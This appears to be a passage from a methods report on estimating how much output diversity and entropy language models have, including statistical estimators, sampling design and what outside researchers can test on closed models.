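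The collision probability that Skobelev and colleagues used has a better estimator, the share of matching pairs among the draws. This estimate varies by chance but is right on average for any sample size, so it doesn't bias a comparison between models. Thirty draws contain 435 pairs. About 4 of them would match if a model chose uniformly among 100 numbers, and all of them would match if it always gave the same answer.

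Open weights allow a much better estimate of whole-answer entropy, because researchers can add up the entropy of the next-token distribution at each step. That distribution includes the tokens that the model might have chosen but didn't. Cheng and colleagues used this method to estimate 892 nats for Gemma's stories from 100 answers per prompt, whereas counting distinct stories among 100 answers can give an estimate of at most 4.6 nats.

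More answers per prompt don't make up for too few prompts. Suppose prompts' average entropies have a standard deviation of 100 nats, and answers to the same prompt vary around its average with a standard deviation of 200. With 100 answers to each of 100 prompts, the standard error of the overall mean is √(100²/100 + 200²/10,000), or about 10 nats. With 1,000 answers to each of 10 prompts, the total number of answers is the same but the standard error is about 32.

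### What outsiders can measure on closed models

For a closed model, the provider may withhold the base version, the token probabilities or control over sampling. Access differs between services and can change, so a study should record the provider's documentation on the date of each run and test whether the settings work. To test the temperature setting, researchers can repeat the same open-ended prompts at a high and a low temperature and compare how often the answers match at each. If the match rate doesn't change, the service may be ignoring the setting, as nearly half of the services in Parikh's census seemed to do.

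Some services may reveal the probabilities of only the most likely tokens. If the M unlisted tokens have a total probability of r, the entropy is uncertain by up to r × log₂ M bits. With 100,000 unlisted tokens, that is 0.3 bits when r is 2 percent and 5 bits when r is 30 percent. The list is therefore often enough to estimate the entropy of a chat model that concentrates probability on a few tokens, but not that of a model with more varied outputs.

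Outsiders can usually collect repeated answers to the same prompt even when they can't see the model's probabilities. They can then measure how often the answers match, how closely they follow a known random distribution, and whether the most common answer is right as often as the model's consistency suggests. They can also test whether a different prompt recovers good alternatives. These results describe the whole service, which may include hidden instructions, hidden reasoning or stored answers as well as the model.

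Without the base version, nobody outside the company can tell how much entropy post-training removed. Comparing a model's responses to similar prompts can still provide some evidence about the cause. For example, one could ask for many stories about a locksmith and many about a burglar. The safety explanation predicts less variety in the burglar stories, though training examples that treat crime uniformly would have the same effect. If the locksmith stories are just as repetitive, caution about crime can't explain much of the repetition.

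Outsiders can also run part of the factorial experiment if a provider lets customers fine-tune a model, by training one copy on broad examples and another on narrow ones of equal quality. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini in their study of one-sided training. Because the model has already gone through post-training, such an experiment can show how new data changes or restores variety but not what originally removed it.
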